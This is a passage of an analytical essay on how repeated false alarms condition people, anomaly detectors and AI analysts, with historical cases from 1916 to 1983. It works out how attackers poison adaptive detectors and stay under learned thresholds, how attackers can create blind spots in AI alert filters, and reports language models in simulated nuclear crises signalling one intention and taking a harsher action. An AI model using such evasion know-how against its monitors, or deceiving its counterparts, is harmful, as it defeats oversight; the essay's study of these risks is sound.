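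Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they ignored true alerts or took longer to respond. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. They were watching the same traffic as the detector, so they could see for themselves when an alert was wrong. The students who could check behaved similarly.

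The result has two limits. When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts, so they responded less when their own judgment helped them least. The alerts were also fairly reliable by the standards of military warning. More than half were true, compared with one in twelve in the earlier example of troop movements. The study is good evidence that skilled people can tolerate an alarm that is wrong nearly half the time, but it does not show how they would respond to one that is wrong 95 percent of the time.

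### Hospitals and security centres

Hospital alarms come much closer to that level. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite research in which 85 to 99.4 percent of clinical alarms were invalid and intensive-care nurses faced up to 350 alarms per bed per day. However, these figures don't measure how the nurses responded.

In a study published in 2015, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and timed their responses to monitor alarms. About 87 percent of alarms in intensive care and 99 percent on an ordinary ward required no action. The more such alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The nurses did not stop responding, however. Part of the delay may also have come from workload, since a patient who sets off many alarms tends to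 keep a nurse busy in other ways.

Evidence from computer security is weaker, although its statistics are widely quoted. Conklin and colleagues repeat the claims that security teams receive 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67 percent of them and find 83 percent to be false. All three figures come from a 2023 Vectra AI report that surveyed analysts, so they reflect analysts' impressions. Vectra AI sells software for detecting attacks and sorting alerts, so it benefits if the problem looks large. None of the figures measures how often analysts miss a real attack because of earlier false alarms.

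Alahmadi and colleagues (2022) also relied on analysts' own accounts, from a small survey and interviews, but asked more useful questions. Many of the alarms that analysts called false were correct detections of harmless activity. For example, an administrator with a legitimate reason to run an unusual command might set off an alarm designed to catch intruders using the same command. Analysts learned which kinds of alarm usually had such an explanation and gave them less attention. A defender watching a neighbour's exercises likewise detects real activity that is usually harmless.

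Conklin and colleagues describe how this could happen on a submarine, where a technician's display might list a serious intrusion beside notices about printer software and faults that the crew cannot fix at sea. They argue that the technician will learn to ignore the display, and that the crew will be busiest when an intrusion would do the most damage. The workload experiment makes this plausible, but they propose a design without testing it on a crew.

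### Storms, fires and sirens

Civil warnings reach untrained people who may hear an alarm only a few times a year. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at getting people to act. Some of the best evidence comes from the United States, where Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of earlier warnings in the same area that had been false. They estimated that a similar tornado would cause 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries in areas where that share was one standard deviation higher.

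This is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter measured casualties and inferred that people were ignoring warnings. Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked residents what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to report taking shelter, which supports the inference. However, their beliefs about how often warnings were false did not match their county's record. The record may have affected them indirectly, perhaps through neighbours and local broadcasters, or some other difference between the counties may explain both the false alarms and the lower rate of sheltering.

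A single false alarm may do little harm. In 1996, South Carolina authorities ordered coastal evacuations before Hurricane Bertha, which largely spared the state, and before Hurricane Fran two months later. Dow and Cutter surveyed residents and found that the needless first evacuation had little influence on their response to the second order.

False alarms can also make officials slower to issue the next warning. Before Hurricane Alicia struck Texas in 1983, local officials held back from recommending evacuation because an earlier evacuation had proved unnecessary and they feared being wrong again. A study that measures only how people respond to warnings would miss this effect, because it occurs before a warning is issued.

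What people say about warnings is harder to interpret. For her doctoral research, Brenda Mackie surveyed Australians in bushfire-prone areas. According to Bushfire CRC's *Psychological preparedness for bushfires*, their warning fatigue was unexpectedly highest at the beginning of the fire season and then fell. Habituation would predict that fatigue would be lowest after the winter break and highest by the end of the summer. Perhaps warnings seem abstract until there is smoke in the air. Mackie's questionnaire measured attitudes, and people who say they are sick of warnings may still leave when a fire approaches.

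People can also remain afraid of an alarm but become less willing to act on it. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, near Seattle, where sirens that warn of a dam failure have gone off falsely several times. One resident finds the sound so distressing that she leaves town every Wednesday, when the siren routinely sounds. She told Nautilus that at another unexpected alarm she would probably panic, but would wait to find out whether it was real. Breznitz's heart-rate measurements would have missed this kind of cry-wolf effect, because her fear has persisted. Another resident drove to the evacuation site each time the sirens went off falsely.

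### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

The closest thing to a direct wartime measurement comes from Ukraine, where the government warns of air attacks through a smartphone app. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to track how people moved after more than 3,000 alerts. At first people reacted sharply and quickly sought shelter, but their response weakened as the war went on.

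People responded least when they had been living under emergency conditions for a long time, which suggests fatigue more than calculation. The decline might have been harmless if people had learned to stay close to shelter and so had less far to move, or sensible if they had learned which alerts were unreliable, but the researchers found that neither explanation accounted for it.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimated that people's response to the alerts had prevented casualties equal to 35 to 45 percent of those observed. If people had kept responding as they did at first, they could have avoided a further 8 to 15 percent of the casualties in the later periods. These estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened to people who stayed where they were, and phone location data cannot show a move from a bedroom to a windowless corridor. Still, the study followed a large part of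 a country's population under real attack, and found that their response declined substantially but did not disappear.

### When an opponent causes the false alarms

Breznitz distinguished naive dangers, such as storms, from cynical ones, in which an enemy can exploit the false alarms. Nearly all the measurements concern naive dangers, so they apply to deliberate false alarms most directly when the defender thinks the alarms are accidental. The British radar operators of 1942, for example, blamed the atmosphere and had no more reason to be suspicious than a nurse with a faulty monitor.

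A defender that knows a hostile neighbour is behind the alarms might be more careful than the students were. Manzey and colleagues told their students exactly how reliable the alarm was, and its reliability stayed constant. The defender can't assume this when the neighbour can choose when to attack. But if the defender still bases its response on how often past alarms were real, the neighbour can exploit that habit.

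In the mobilisation game described earlier, the neighbour gained 10 from a surprise attack and lost 30 from one that met a ready defender. Suppose it now attacks on one mobilisation in n, and the defender prepares for one in n. If each mobilisation costs the neighbour m, its average gain for each attack is

10(1 − 1/n) − 30/n − nm = 10 − 40/n − nm.

The best choice of n is √(40/m). If m is 0.1, the neighbour should attack on one mobilisation in twenty. Its attack then surprises the defender 95 percent of the time, and it gains 6, net of all the mobilisations. Feints stop being worthwhile when m rises above 0.625, which is a sixteenth of the gain from surprise. The calculation assumes that the defender goes back to matching after each attack, which a country that had just been invaded might not do.

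Since late 2022, Ukraine has often sounded air-raid alerts across the whole country when a Russian MiG-31K takes off, because the aircraft can carry a missile that arrives within minutes. Many of these flights launch nothing. Russia may be training its crews or trying to exhaust the Ukrainians, and the people in the shelters cannot tell which. Russia can interrupt the work and sleep of millions for the cost of one aircraft's fuel, so even a small decline in people's response to the alerts could make the flight worthwhile.

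A cabinet deciding whether to mobilise hears few alarms and can ask for more evidence, so it should behave more like the students who could check, among whom the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. But those students could check exactly what they doubted, and their checks always gave the right answer. When a government checks a report of troops on the border, it usually learns that the troops are there, which it already knew. It needs evidence of what the attacker intends to do, like the warning that Israel received from Ashraf Marwan in 1973, and the attacker will try to hide or falsify that evidence.

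## Can automated detectors and AI analysts be conditioned?

A fixed detector, which always applies the same rule, responds to the hundredth mobilisation on a border exactly as it did to the first, so it is not subject to the cry-wolf effect. But somebody still has to act on its alarms, and an attacker can wear that person down. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, mention attackers who send a detector so much junk that the false alarms drive its operator to switch it off.

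Normal activity changes over time. Network traffic, for example, varies with the time of day. Designers therefore often give a detector an adaptive baseline, a model of normal activity that it updates continually from recent observations. This reduces false alarms, but it also lets an attacker change what the detector treats as normal. An attack that the detector treats as normal raises no alarm, so even a vigilant operator has nothing to respond to.

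### How a moving average misses a slow rise

Suppose a detector counts the trucks near a border each day. It raises an alarm if the count exceeds its baseline by more than k, and then moves the baseline a fraction a of the way towards the count. If today's gap between the count and the baseline is d, and the count rises by g trucks a day, tomorrow's gap is

(1 − a)d + g.

The gap grows until the baseline is rising as fast as the count. That happens when ad = g, or

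d = g/a.

A gap that starts at zero approaches g/a from below, so if g/a is less than k, the detector never raises an alarm, however long the rise continues.

In the table, the count starts at 100, a is 0.1 and k is 20. The last column is for a detector that always compares the count with the original 100.

| Change in the daily count | Alarm with a moving baseline | Alarm with a fixed reference |
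|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 a day | Never | From day 21 |
| Rises by 2 a day | Never | From day 11 |
| Rises by 3 a day | From day 11 | From day 7 |
| Jumps by 100 and stays there | For 16 days | For as long as it lasts |
| Jumps by 25 and stays there | For 3 days | For as long as it lasts |

If traffic rises by one truck a day, the count doubles to 200 in 100 days, but by then the baseline has reached 190. The fastest rise that avoids an alarm is ak, or two trucks a day, so the neighbour could double its traffic in 50 days. A detector that learns faster is easier to fool this way. If a were 0.2, the neighbour could add four trucks a day.

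A sudden jump to 200 trucks does set off the moving-baseline alarm, but if nobody acts within 16 days, the alarm stops even though all the trucks are still there.

A detector with a fixed reference catches all of these changes, including the harmless ones. If the jump of 25 came from a new factory, the detector would raise an alarm every day until somebody reset it, and the people receiving the alarms would probably start ignoring them.

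### Repeated exercises and a learned threshold

An attacker can also change what counts as normal by repeating a large exercise, without building up gradually, because many detectors set their threshold from recent variability. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary) above the average.

Suppose the neighbour holds an exercise on a share p of days, each time adding the same number of trucks, D. If the count is otherwise steady, the exercises raise the average by pD and make the standard deviation D√(p(1 − p)). An exercise day is then (1 − p)D above the average, which in standard deviations is

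√((1 − p)/p).

The formula no longer depends on the number of trucks, so it makes no difference whether the neighbour adds 100 or 10,000. If exercises take place on one day in 50, the truck count on each exercise day is seven standard deviations above the average and sets off the alarm. If they take place on one day in ten, the count is exactly three standard deviations above the average, which does not set it off. An attack that began with the same number of trucks would not set it off either.

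A detector can be conditioned this way even though it has no fear and doesn't estimate the neighbour's intentions, but only if the neighbour holds military exercises often and the detector keeps learning from the exercise days. An army that exercised twice a year, as Egypt did before 1973, would still set off the alarm each time.

### Attackers who supply the training data

In the 2000s, computer scientists studying detectors for network attacks worked out much of the theory of such gradual shifts. They call it poisoning when an attacker feeds a detector misleading data to learn from.

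Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that averages past observations and raises an alarm when a new one falls too far from the average. One version works like the truck counter, but measures many features of the traffic at once. Suppose the average is based on n observations and the detector accepts anything within a distance r of it. Each accepted observation can then shift the average by at most r/n. Shifting it by D times r takes at least Dn observations, so the minimum number needed grows in proportion to the shift.

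A detector that keeps all its past observations is much harder to shift, because each new observation is a smaller part of a growing total. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had shown in 2006 that the number of observations an attacker needs then grows exponentially with the size of the shift, roughly as n(eᴰ − 1), where n is the number of observations the detector starts with and D is the shift divided by r. If n is 1,000, a shift of three times r takes about 3,000 observations against a detector with a limited memory and 19,000 against one that keeps them all. A shift of six times r takes 6,000 and about 400,000, respectively. But a detector that keeps all its observations also adjusts slowly when normal activity changes.

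An attacker on a busy network also has to overcome everyone else's traffic, which keeps pulling the average back. Using real web traffic and 20 known attacks, Kloft and Laskov calculated that an attacker would have to control about 5.5 to 15 percent of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack they predicted a critical share of 15.2 percent, and in simulations the poisoning failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16.

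As the average moves towards the attack, ordinary visitors begin to look abnormal, so a rising false-alarm rate is also a warning. Kloft and Laskov therefore proposed holding new data back, perhaps for a day, and switching off the learning if false alarms pass a set limit.

Both protections depend on a large supply of data that the attacker does not control. A website gets this data from its other visitors, but a detector watching one neighbour's army gets all its data from that army, which the neighbour controls. It has no honest traffic that would suddenly look abnormal and reveal the scheme. Results from network security may therefore make military detectors look safer than they are.

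Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied a different detector, which learned the usual pattern of traffic across a large network and looked for departures from it. Each of the three poisoning schemes they tested could substantially improve an attacker's chance of evading detection. In related experiments, the detector missed about 4 percent of attacks after learning from clean data, but half of them after three weeks of gradually increased poisoning. As a defence, the researchers replaced the detector's statistical method with one less easily swayed by unusual data.

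### Later defences

A newer approach keeps both kinds of reference. *Q-TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for quantum key distribution, a way of sharing encryption keys by sending light. The monitor compares recent readings with the ones just before them and with readings from when the equipment first went into service. The moving comparison ignores slow, harmless drift, which would otherwise make the monitor less sensitive. A slow enough attack can evade the moving comparison. The fixed comparison will eventually catch that attack, but this may be too late for a defender who needs to act before an invasion.

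With a moving comparison, a detector's response to a change can also fade while the change persists. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports tests of a detector for changes in the behaviour of AI agents. As the agents drifted from their original behaviour, the detector's anomaly score rose to 0.388. It then fell to 0.270 over the next 38 steps, because the changed behaviour had become part of the recent history that the detector used for comparison. An operator watching only the score might have concluded that the problem was going away.

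The same detector also missed that the agents were passing tasks down longer and longer chains of other agents. It counted only how often the agents used each tool, so a better baseline would not have helped.

An attacker cannot retrain a detector's reference if it comes from physics. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that plan machine maintenance from sensor readings. Against an attack that stayed the same, a standard statistical detector caught every case and did slightly better than a check based on physics. When the attacker adapted to the defence, the physical check did about ten times better. A learned threshold has no physical meaning, so nothing limits how much damage an attacker can do while staying below it. With the physical check, the defender can calculate in advance the most damage an attacker could do undetected. A border detector could similarly start from the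 number of troops an invasion would need rather than the number usually present.

Some designers let the detector keep learning but control what it learns from. *METANOIA* (2025) does this for software that looks for intruders in a computer's activity logs. Detectors that stop learning become outdated as people change how they use their machines, but a detector that learns from everything can come to treat an intruder's behaviour as normal. The system therefore has to identify harmless activity first, and if it makes mistakes, further learning can make it worse at finding attacks. A neighbour's exercise is a particularly hard case because it may be harmless when the detector learns from it and still help to hide a later attack.

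### AI that screens alerts

Security teams also use AI to process the alerts a detector raises. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 studies of such systems. Some filter out alerts that are probably harmless, and others rank the rest or group related alerts into a single incident. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise an incident and explain it to an analyst.

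These tools can remove much routine work. One system in the survey, DeepCASE, cut analysts' workload by about 90 percent in its evaluation, and a filter tested on a company's own logs reduced false positives by 53 percent. These reductions matter because real attacks are so rare that in one large security centre, only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were connected to one. At that rate, a team that received 10,000 alerts a day would have one connected to a real attack, and a filter that removed 90 percent of the alerts would leave 1,000 to review.

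The filter will sometimes suppress a true alert. Ndichu and colleagues report that working systems typically aim to suppress fewer than 2 percent of them. For the team with one true alert a day, a 2 percent loss would mean missing one about every 50 days. But that average is reassuring only if the losses are random. If the filter suppresses a whole class of alerts, an attacker who stays within that class can go unnoticed every time.

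A filter can learn such a blind spot from the analysts it is meant to help. Designers commonly train filters on analysts' past decisions. If tired analysts have been closing a certain kind of alert without looking, the filter learns to close it too. Ndichu and colleagues warn that labels from tired analysts may contain the biases the software is supposed to correct. DeepCASE saves analysts time by having them label groups of similar events instead of single ones, but a wrong label could affect every alert in the group.

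A filter trained by careful analysts can also learn to suppress real attacks. Suppose one alert in 500 of a certain kind is a real attack. The chance that the first 200 include no attack is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. In that case, analysts who investigated all 200 would probably find them harmless, and a filter trained on their verdicts might suppress later alerts of that kind, including the one that could have changed the analysts' minds. By contrast, a person who pays less attention to a familiar alarm still hears it and may notice if something about it is different.

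Over time, such a system may suppress more and more alerts, which Ndichu and colleagues call suppression drift. They also warn of "attacker-controlled blind spots", which an outsider could create by repeatedly setting off harmless alerts. They believe the field still lacks an auditable way to feed analysts' verdicts back into detectors that guards against both problems.

It is not clear how easily an attacker could create a blind spot in practice. Only nine of the 87 studies used real alerts from a security centre or tested a system in operation, and few tested any system against an attacker who adapted to it. One exception is R-CAID, which traces suspicious activity back to its origin on a computer. Its score fell only from 0.99 to 0.94 when an attacker knew how it worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, so a filter need not be easy to fool.

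### The hacked alert apps

Someone who breaks into a warning system can trigger false alarms without staging a threat. On the evening of 1 November 2026, hackers sent false warnings through Air Alert, a phone app that about 6.6 million Ukrainians use. Averre (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred* that a monitoring service counted 122 false events in seven minutes, including 103 air-raid alerts. Other messages warned of radiation, chemical hazards and a Russian ballistic missile.

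Antoniuk received several of the messages in Kyiv and reports in *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps to spread fake nuclear attack warnings* (2026) that they looked genuine and that the app announced them in its usual voice. According to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian news report *Developers of "Air Alert" comment at length on the hacking of the app* (2026), the intruders had reached only an operator's control panel, not the software on people's phones. The panel was enough because the rest of the system passed on whatever came from it. Other warning services copied the alerts automatically, and some loudspeakers in the Lviv region broadcast a false radiation warning.

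About three hours later, users of an app run by Russia's emergencies ministry received warnings that nuclear warheads were on their way. The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026) reports that identical messages appeared in at least ten Russian regions. The ministry confirmed the hack but said sirens, text messages and broadcasts were unaffected. Ukraine's emergency service said the national warning system was still working.

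Nobody has established who carried out either attack. A previously unknown group calling itself Hitcore Corp claimed the one in Ukraine, and the Ukrainian air force said the enemy had probably compromised the app. A group called DC8044, which describes itself as an independent hacking community in Kyiv, claimed the one in Russia. Antoniuk treats the second attack as retaliation for the first. The Insider found no confirmation that the same people were behind both.

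The purpose is also uncertain. In Chyrenko's *The CCD explains why hackers broke into the Air Alert app* (2026), an official at Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation blames Russia and says such attacks aim to sow distrust as well as disrupt the service. He adds that Ukrainians mostly stayed calm. He may be right about the aim, but his centre's job is to counter Russian disinformation, and he offers no evidence from the hackers.

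The messages look more like an attempt to cause panic or win attention than a careful attempt at conditioning, although they could still damage trust. The hackers announced several catastrophes at once and linked to their own channel, and the authorities quickly exposed the fraud. Someone who wanted people to stop responding to air-raid alerts would do better to add a few believable false ones each week.

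The hackers' 103 false air-raid alerts were only slightly more than Ukraine's usual daily total. Averre reports more than 7,700 regional air-raid alarms there between 1 July and 24 September 2026, or about 90 a day. If people respond less from now on, it is more likely because they know an enemy may be able to write the alerts than because of the number of false ones. Phone location data, which researchers also used earlier in the war, could show whether the response to genuine alerts has changed.

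The interruption was the more certain harm. The developers switched off notifications and took a couple of hours to restore the main services, and the app's map of incoming threats stayed off for longer. Another service spent more than an hour separating real alerts from false ones. Many people would not have received their usual warning of a missile attack during that time, even if they trusted it as much as before.

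Similar hacks had happened before. In February 2023, false air-raid warnings went out on radio and television in several Russian regions, and later that year hackers sent a fake nuclear warning through an Israeli rocket-alert app. Faking an alert takes far fewer resources than mobilising an army, but an intruder usually loses access once the operators notice. A few convincing false alerts could therefore be more useful to an attacker than 122 obvious ones.

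### Deceiving military AI

Military writers have begun to treat the enemy's software as a target for deception. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that deceivers should now aim at the whole automated chain that detects and classifies targets, as well as the enemy commander. He served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded a company that makes decoys, so he has experience of the subject and a commercial interest in it.

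Maurin's own example involves people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that his unit thought Russian troops might have taken. Within two minutes, Russian soldiers came out of a bunker to check, and a drone overhead detected them. The trick worked because the soldiers responded, so it was closer to reconnaissance than to conditioning. Maurin says he is proposing the effect on automated classifiers and has not observed it.

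Russian air attacks are a larger example. Since 2024 Russia has sent unarmed drones alongside armed ones, using a lens to make the decoys look similar on radar. Maurin cites reports that decoys made up half of some swarms. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. So far the decoys seem to have worked mainly by using up missiles, which works only if the defender keeps responding.

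Conditioning could enter at the next step, when a classifier is trained on confirmed decoys. Maurin expects such a classifier to learn to recognise them. This would save missiles, but if Russia then put explosives in drones with the same radar signature, the classifier would label them harmless. It is not publicly known whether this has happened to any air-defence classifier. A defender could reduce the risk by continuing to shoot down or inspect some of the apparent decoys.

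*AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026) reports a warning from an American special operations leader about the wider effect of such deception on judgment. The warning is a forecast, and it concerns people misled by AI more than AI systems conditioned by repeated false alarms.

### Do language models discount repeated warnings?

A language model that reads intelligence reports could behave like either kind of detector. If its developers do not retrain it and it reads each report with no record of earlier ones, earlier false alarms cannot affect it. But if it sees those false alarms alongside a new alarm, it can discount the new one as a person would. It can also learn to discount alarms if developers train it on the judgments of analysts who did.

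The closest evidence comes from simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. All three language models are now well behind the leading ones. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match the signal.

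Claude came closest to building trust and then breaking it. At low stakes, its actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Once the crisis reached nuclear levels, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of its mid-level actions and 60 percent of its high-level actions. This resembles the patient attacker in Axelrod's model, who saves a surprise until the stakes are high. Payne calls the early honesty a deliberate attempt to build trust. That can't be inferred from the match rates alone, because a model that was honest when little was at stake and aggressive when it was losing would produce the same rates.

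The models also discounted threats that their opponents had not carried out. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn. It noted that GPT-5.2 had not carried out a recent nuclear threat, and took this as a sign that its opponent's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a threat of strategic nuclear attack and won.

In another game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, sometimes announcing stronger action than it took. Gemini cited this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game escalated to full nuclear war. Payne says GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation. But the game was about to end and GPT-5.2 was trying to stop its opponent in time, so it may have abandoned its usual restraint under pressure rather than used that restraint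 to prepare a surprise.

Gemini came closest to describing conditioning explicitly. It wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide the move to a real strategic strike, but then forecast only a nuclear threat. The game ended in full nuclear war. Payne presents this as a case where a model saw the danger but failed to use it in its forecast. The forecast missed by less than the outcome suggests, because according to Payne's account of the accidents, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning, only a step or so above a threat, and an accident escalated it to full nuclear war.

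The design of the games may also have encouraged discounting. Payne gave the models a memory that weighted recent behaviour heavily and let older behaviour fade, much like a moving average, except that large betrayals stayed prominent. A model that had not yet been betrayed was therefore working mainly from its opponent's recent restraint, and might have forecast differently with the full record.

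These games were not a controlled test of repeated warnings, because each model's opponents behaved differently every time and no experimenter varied the number of false alarms while holding everything else constant. A direct test would show a model the same warning after zero, five or fifty false alarms. The experimenter would also set the true rate of attacks and the penalty for responding, as Manzey and colleagues did with their students. No such experiment on language models seems to have been published.

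Such a test would be easier to run on a model than on a person. Researchers could give one copy of the model fifty false alarms one at a time, and tell another copy in a single sentence that there had been fifty. Both would have the same evidence about the attacker. If the first copy responded less to a new alarm, the cause would be the repetition itself, and this would be the closest a language model could come to habituation. Researchers could also tell some copies that an enemy caused the false alarms and others that a faulty sensor did. A model that discounted later alarms equally in both cases could be conditioned by anyone able to add alarms to its record.

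## When does a deliberate alarm provoke an attack instead?

In August 1916, during the Battle of the Somme, British naval intelligence planted signs that Britain was about to land troops in German-occupied Belgium. The planners wanted Germany to keep soldiers on the Belgian coast instead of sending them to the Somme. The Germans believed the signs and moved troops to the coast. Other British authorities, who knew nothing about the ruse, heard of the German movement and took it for preparation to invade England.

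Troops gathering to defend a coast look much like an invasion force. The scare did no lasting harm because the people who caused it were on the same side as the people it frightened. Two hostile governments would have found it harder to clear up the mistake. If Britain had rushed troops to its east coast ports, German agents would have reported soldiers massing opposite Belgium, making the invented landing more believable.

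Deceivers often can't see how their target is reacting, so they can't tell whether a feint has worked or has frightened the target too much. The British Naval Staff's *The Dover Command* (1922), an official history, describes an earlier attempt to hold German troops on the same coast while the army attacked elsewhere. On 25 September 1915 five ships fired 194 rounds at whatever prominent targets they could shell safely, with nobody spotting where the shells fell. After three more days of firing, spread over about a week, the admiral in charge decided that he had reached the "useful limit of pretence". The historians had no information on whether the firing kept any Germans on the coast.

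Some alarms may be meant to provoke. On 30 July 1914 a Berlin newspaper wrongly reported that Germany had mobilised, and the German government denied it within hours. One British diplomat believed that Germany deliberately used false rumours of its own mobilisation to draw a violent response from Russia. Russia ordered general mobilisation that day, but its leaders had been arguing about it for days and had other reasons to do it. A government that wants a war can gain by making its opponent appear to start it, but the diplomat's suspicion does not prove that Germany planned this.

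### Egypt in Sinai, 1960 and 1967

Egypt twice sent its army into Sinai in response to reports that Israel was about to attack Syria. Israel responded quietly the first time, but the second time it struck first.

The earlier crisis followed an Israeli raid on the Syrian village of Tawfiq on 31 January 1960. Egypt and Syria were then a single state, the United Arab Republic, under President Gamal Abdel Nasser. In mid-February Nasser received inaccurate information that Israeli troops were massing against Syria, and he moved much of his army towards Israel's southern border. Until then Egypt had kept only an infantry brigade, some reconnaissance units and up to 100 tanks in Sinai. Israeli intelligence thought that the 1956 defeat still deterred Egypt, and did not notice the move for several days. By most accounts Israel then had only twenty or thirty tanks in the south to face several hundred.

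David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, sent troops south under the code name Rotem and called up some reservists. He made no public threats, and censors kept the crisis out of the newspapers. In early March the Egyptian troops began to go home. Nasser told his public that he had saved Syria from an attack.

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union passed Nasser a similar report, also false. According to the Israeli historian Benny Morris, Nasser checked it and learned it was false, but told Egyptians that the Israeli troops were there. The next day he again sent his army into Sinai, but this time he went much further.

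| | February–March 1960 | May–June 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian deployment | Quiet | Public, with troops marching through Cairo |
| UN peacekeepers in Sinai | Stayed | Left at Nasser's demand |
| Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea | Open to Israeli ships | Closed to them |
| Other Arab armies | Syria only | Syria, Jordan and Iraq |
| Israeli response | Limited and quiet | General mobilisation, then attack |

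Israeli intelligence at first took the new deployment for a repeat of 1960, so to that extent the earlier false alarm had the effect a conditioner would want. But the resemblance lasted only a few days. The peacekeepers' departure put the two armies face to face, and Egypt closed the straits, which Israel had said since 1957 it would treat as an act of war. Egyptian aircraft also flew over Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona. None of this had happened in 1960, so that year's quiet ending was no longer a good guide.

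By June Egypt had about 100,000 soldiers in Sinai. Israel, a country of fewer than three million people, had called up reservists to bring its army to about 264,000. It couldn't stay mobilised for long without crippling its economy. In late May the cabinet split evenly over going to war and chose to wait. On 5 June Israel attacked, and within hours it had destroyed most of Egypt's combat aircraft on the ground.

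The success of 1960 may have misled Nasser. The Israeli historian Uri Bar-Joseph, in his study of the Rotem affair, treats it as a step toward the 1967 war. Both crises began with the same kind of report and the same Egyptian move, and after 1960 Nasser had good reason to think that a deployment alone would not start a war.

Nasser's own account supports this only for the opening days. In a speech seven weeks after the defeat, he said he had put the chance of war at 20 percent when he sent the troops, and at 50 percent and later 80 percent when he and his colleagues discussed closing the straits. If he reported those figures honestly, the experience of 1960 may have made the deployment look safe to him, but he still recognized the danger of closing the straits. He had a motive after the defeat to claim that he foresaw the risk, though saying that Israel had surprised him would have been a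 better excuse.

Other pressures can explain why Nasser went on. Arab rivals had mocked him for hiding behind the UN peacekeepers, and his military commander was confident of holding off an Israeli attack. The historian Guy Laron blames belligerent generals in Egypt, Syria and Israel. He argues that economic trouble had left Nasser and the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, too weak to restrain them. Mosaic's *Fabricating the History of the Six Day War* (2017) reports that Bar-Joseph found Laron's book full of factual errors. If Laron is right about Israel, the Egyptian deployment gave Israeli generals an opportunity more than it frightened them. Still, Israel's government held them back for three weeks, and it might have continued to if Nasser had stopped after the deployment.

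Israel's fear may also have been greater than the danger. Yitzhak Rabin, who commanded the army in 1967, said in 1968 that the two divisions Nasser first sent were too few for an offensive and that he did not believe Nasser wanted war. In 1982 Menachem Begin, who had joined the cabinet just before Israel attacked, said that the Egyptian concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to strike. But some historians report that Egyptian commanders planned an attack for late May and that Nasser called it off. Israel's leaders could prefer to strike first without being certain that Egypt would attack, as long as they thought waiting was worse.

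Egypt made waiting look even worse by leaving its air force exposed. Doran (2025), in *The Ultimate Deception*, points out that Nasser moved his army to the border while his fighter jets were parked in neat rows. He compares this with Iran's conduct before the Israeli attack of 13 June 2025. Iran had warned that if Israel struck, it would hit American bases and might rush to build a nuclear weapon, yet some of its most senior officers slept at home that night without special protection.

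Iran's threats probably did not cause that attack, since Israel had already planned a strike for May, which President Trump blocked. Doran also openly admires the Israeli and American leaders he describes. But the comparison points to a mistake that a government making threats can easily make. It may see the threat as a negotiating move and neglect its own defences, while its opponent sees it as a reason to act before it is too late.

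### The war scare of 1983

Soon after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, American bombers began to alarm the Soviet Union on purpose by flying straight at its airspace and turning away at the last moment. Soviet radars switched on and units went on alert. The flights might come several times in a week and then stop for a while. The Americans wanted to unsettle Moscow and to learn how its air defences worked. This was almost the opposite of conditioning, which would have meant repeating the flights until the Soviets stopped caring.

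In April 1983, during a large naval exercise in the north Pacific, American aircraft flew over an island in the Soviet-held Kurils. Moscow protested and punished air-defence officers for failing to respond. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over Soviet territory, killing all 269 people aboard. Ben Fischer, a CIA historian who published a study of the war scare in 1997, thinks the earlier intrusions help explain the shooting. Officers who had seen colleagues punished for inaction had a strong motive to shoot. An American reconnaissance aircraft had also been flying nearby, so they might have mistaken the airliner for it and fired even in a calmer year.

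Meanwhile the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was watching for signs of a nuclear attack through a programme it had begun in 1981, called RYaN from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to look for signs such as lights burning late in defence ministries and unusual blood drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because their superiors in Moscow had asked for them, and the superiors found the reports alarming and asked for more. A warning system that rewards people for finding signs will collect many false ones, and in this case the superiors were too far away to see that the officers sending them had doubts.

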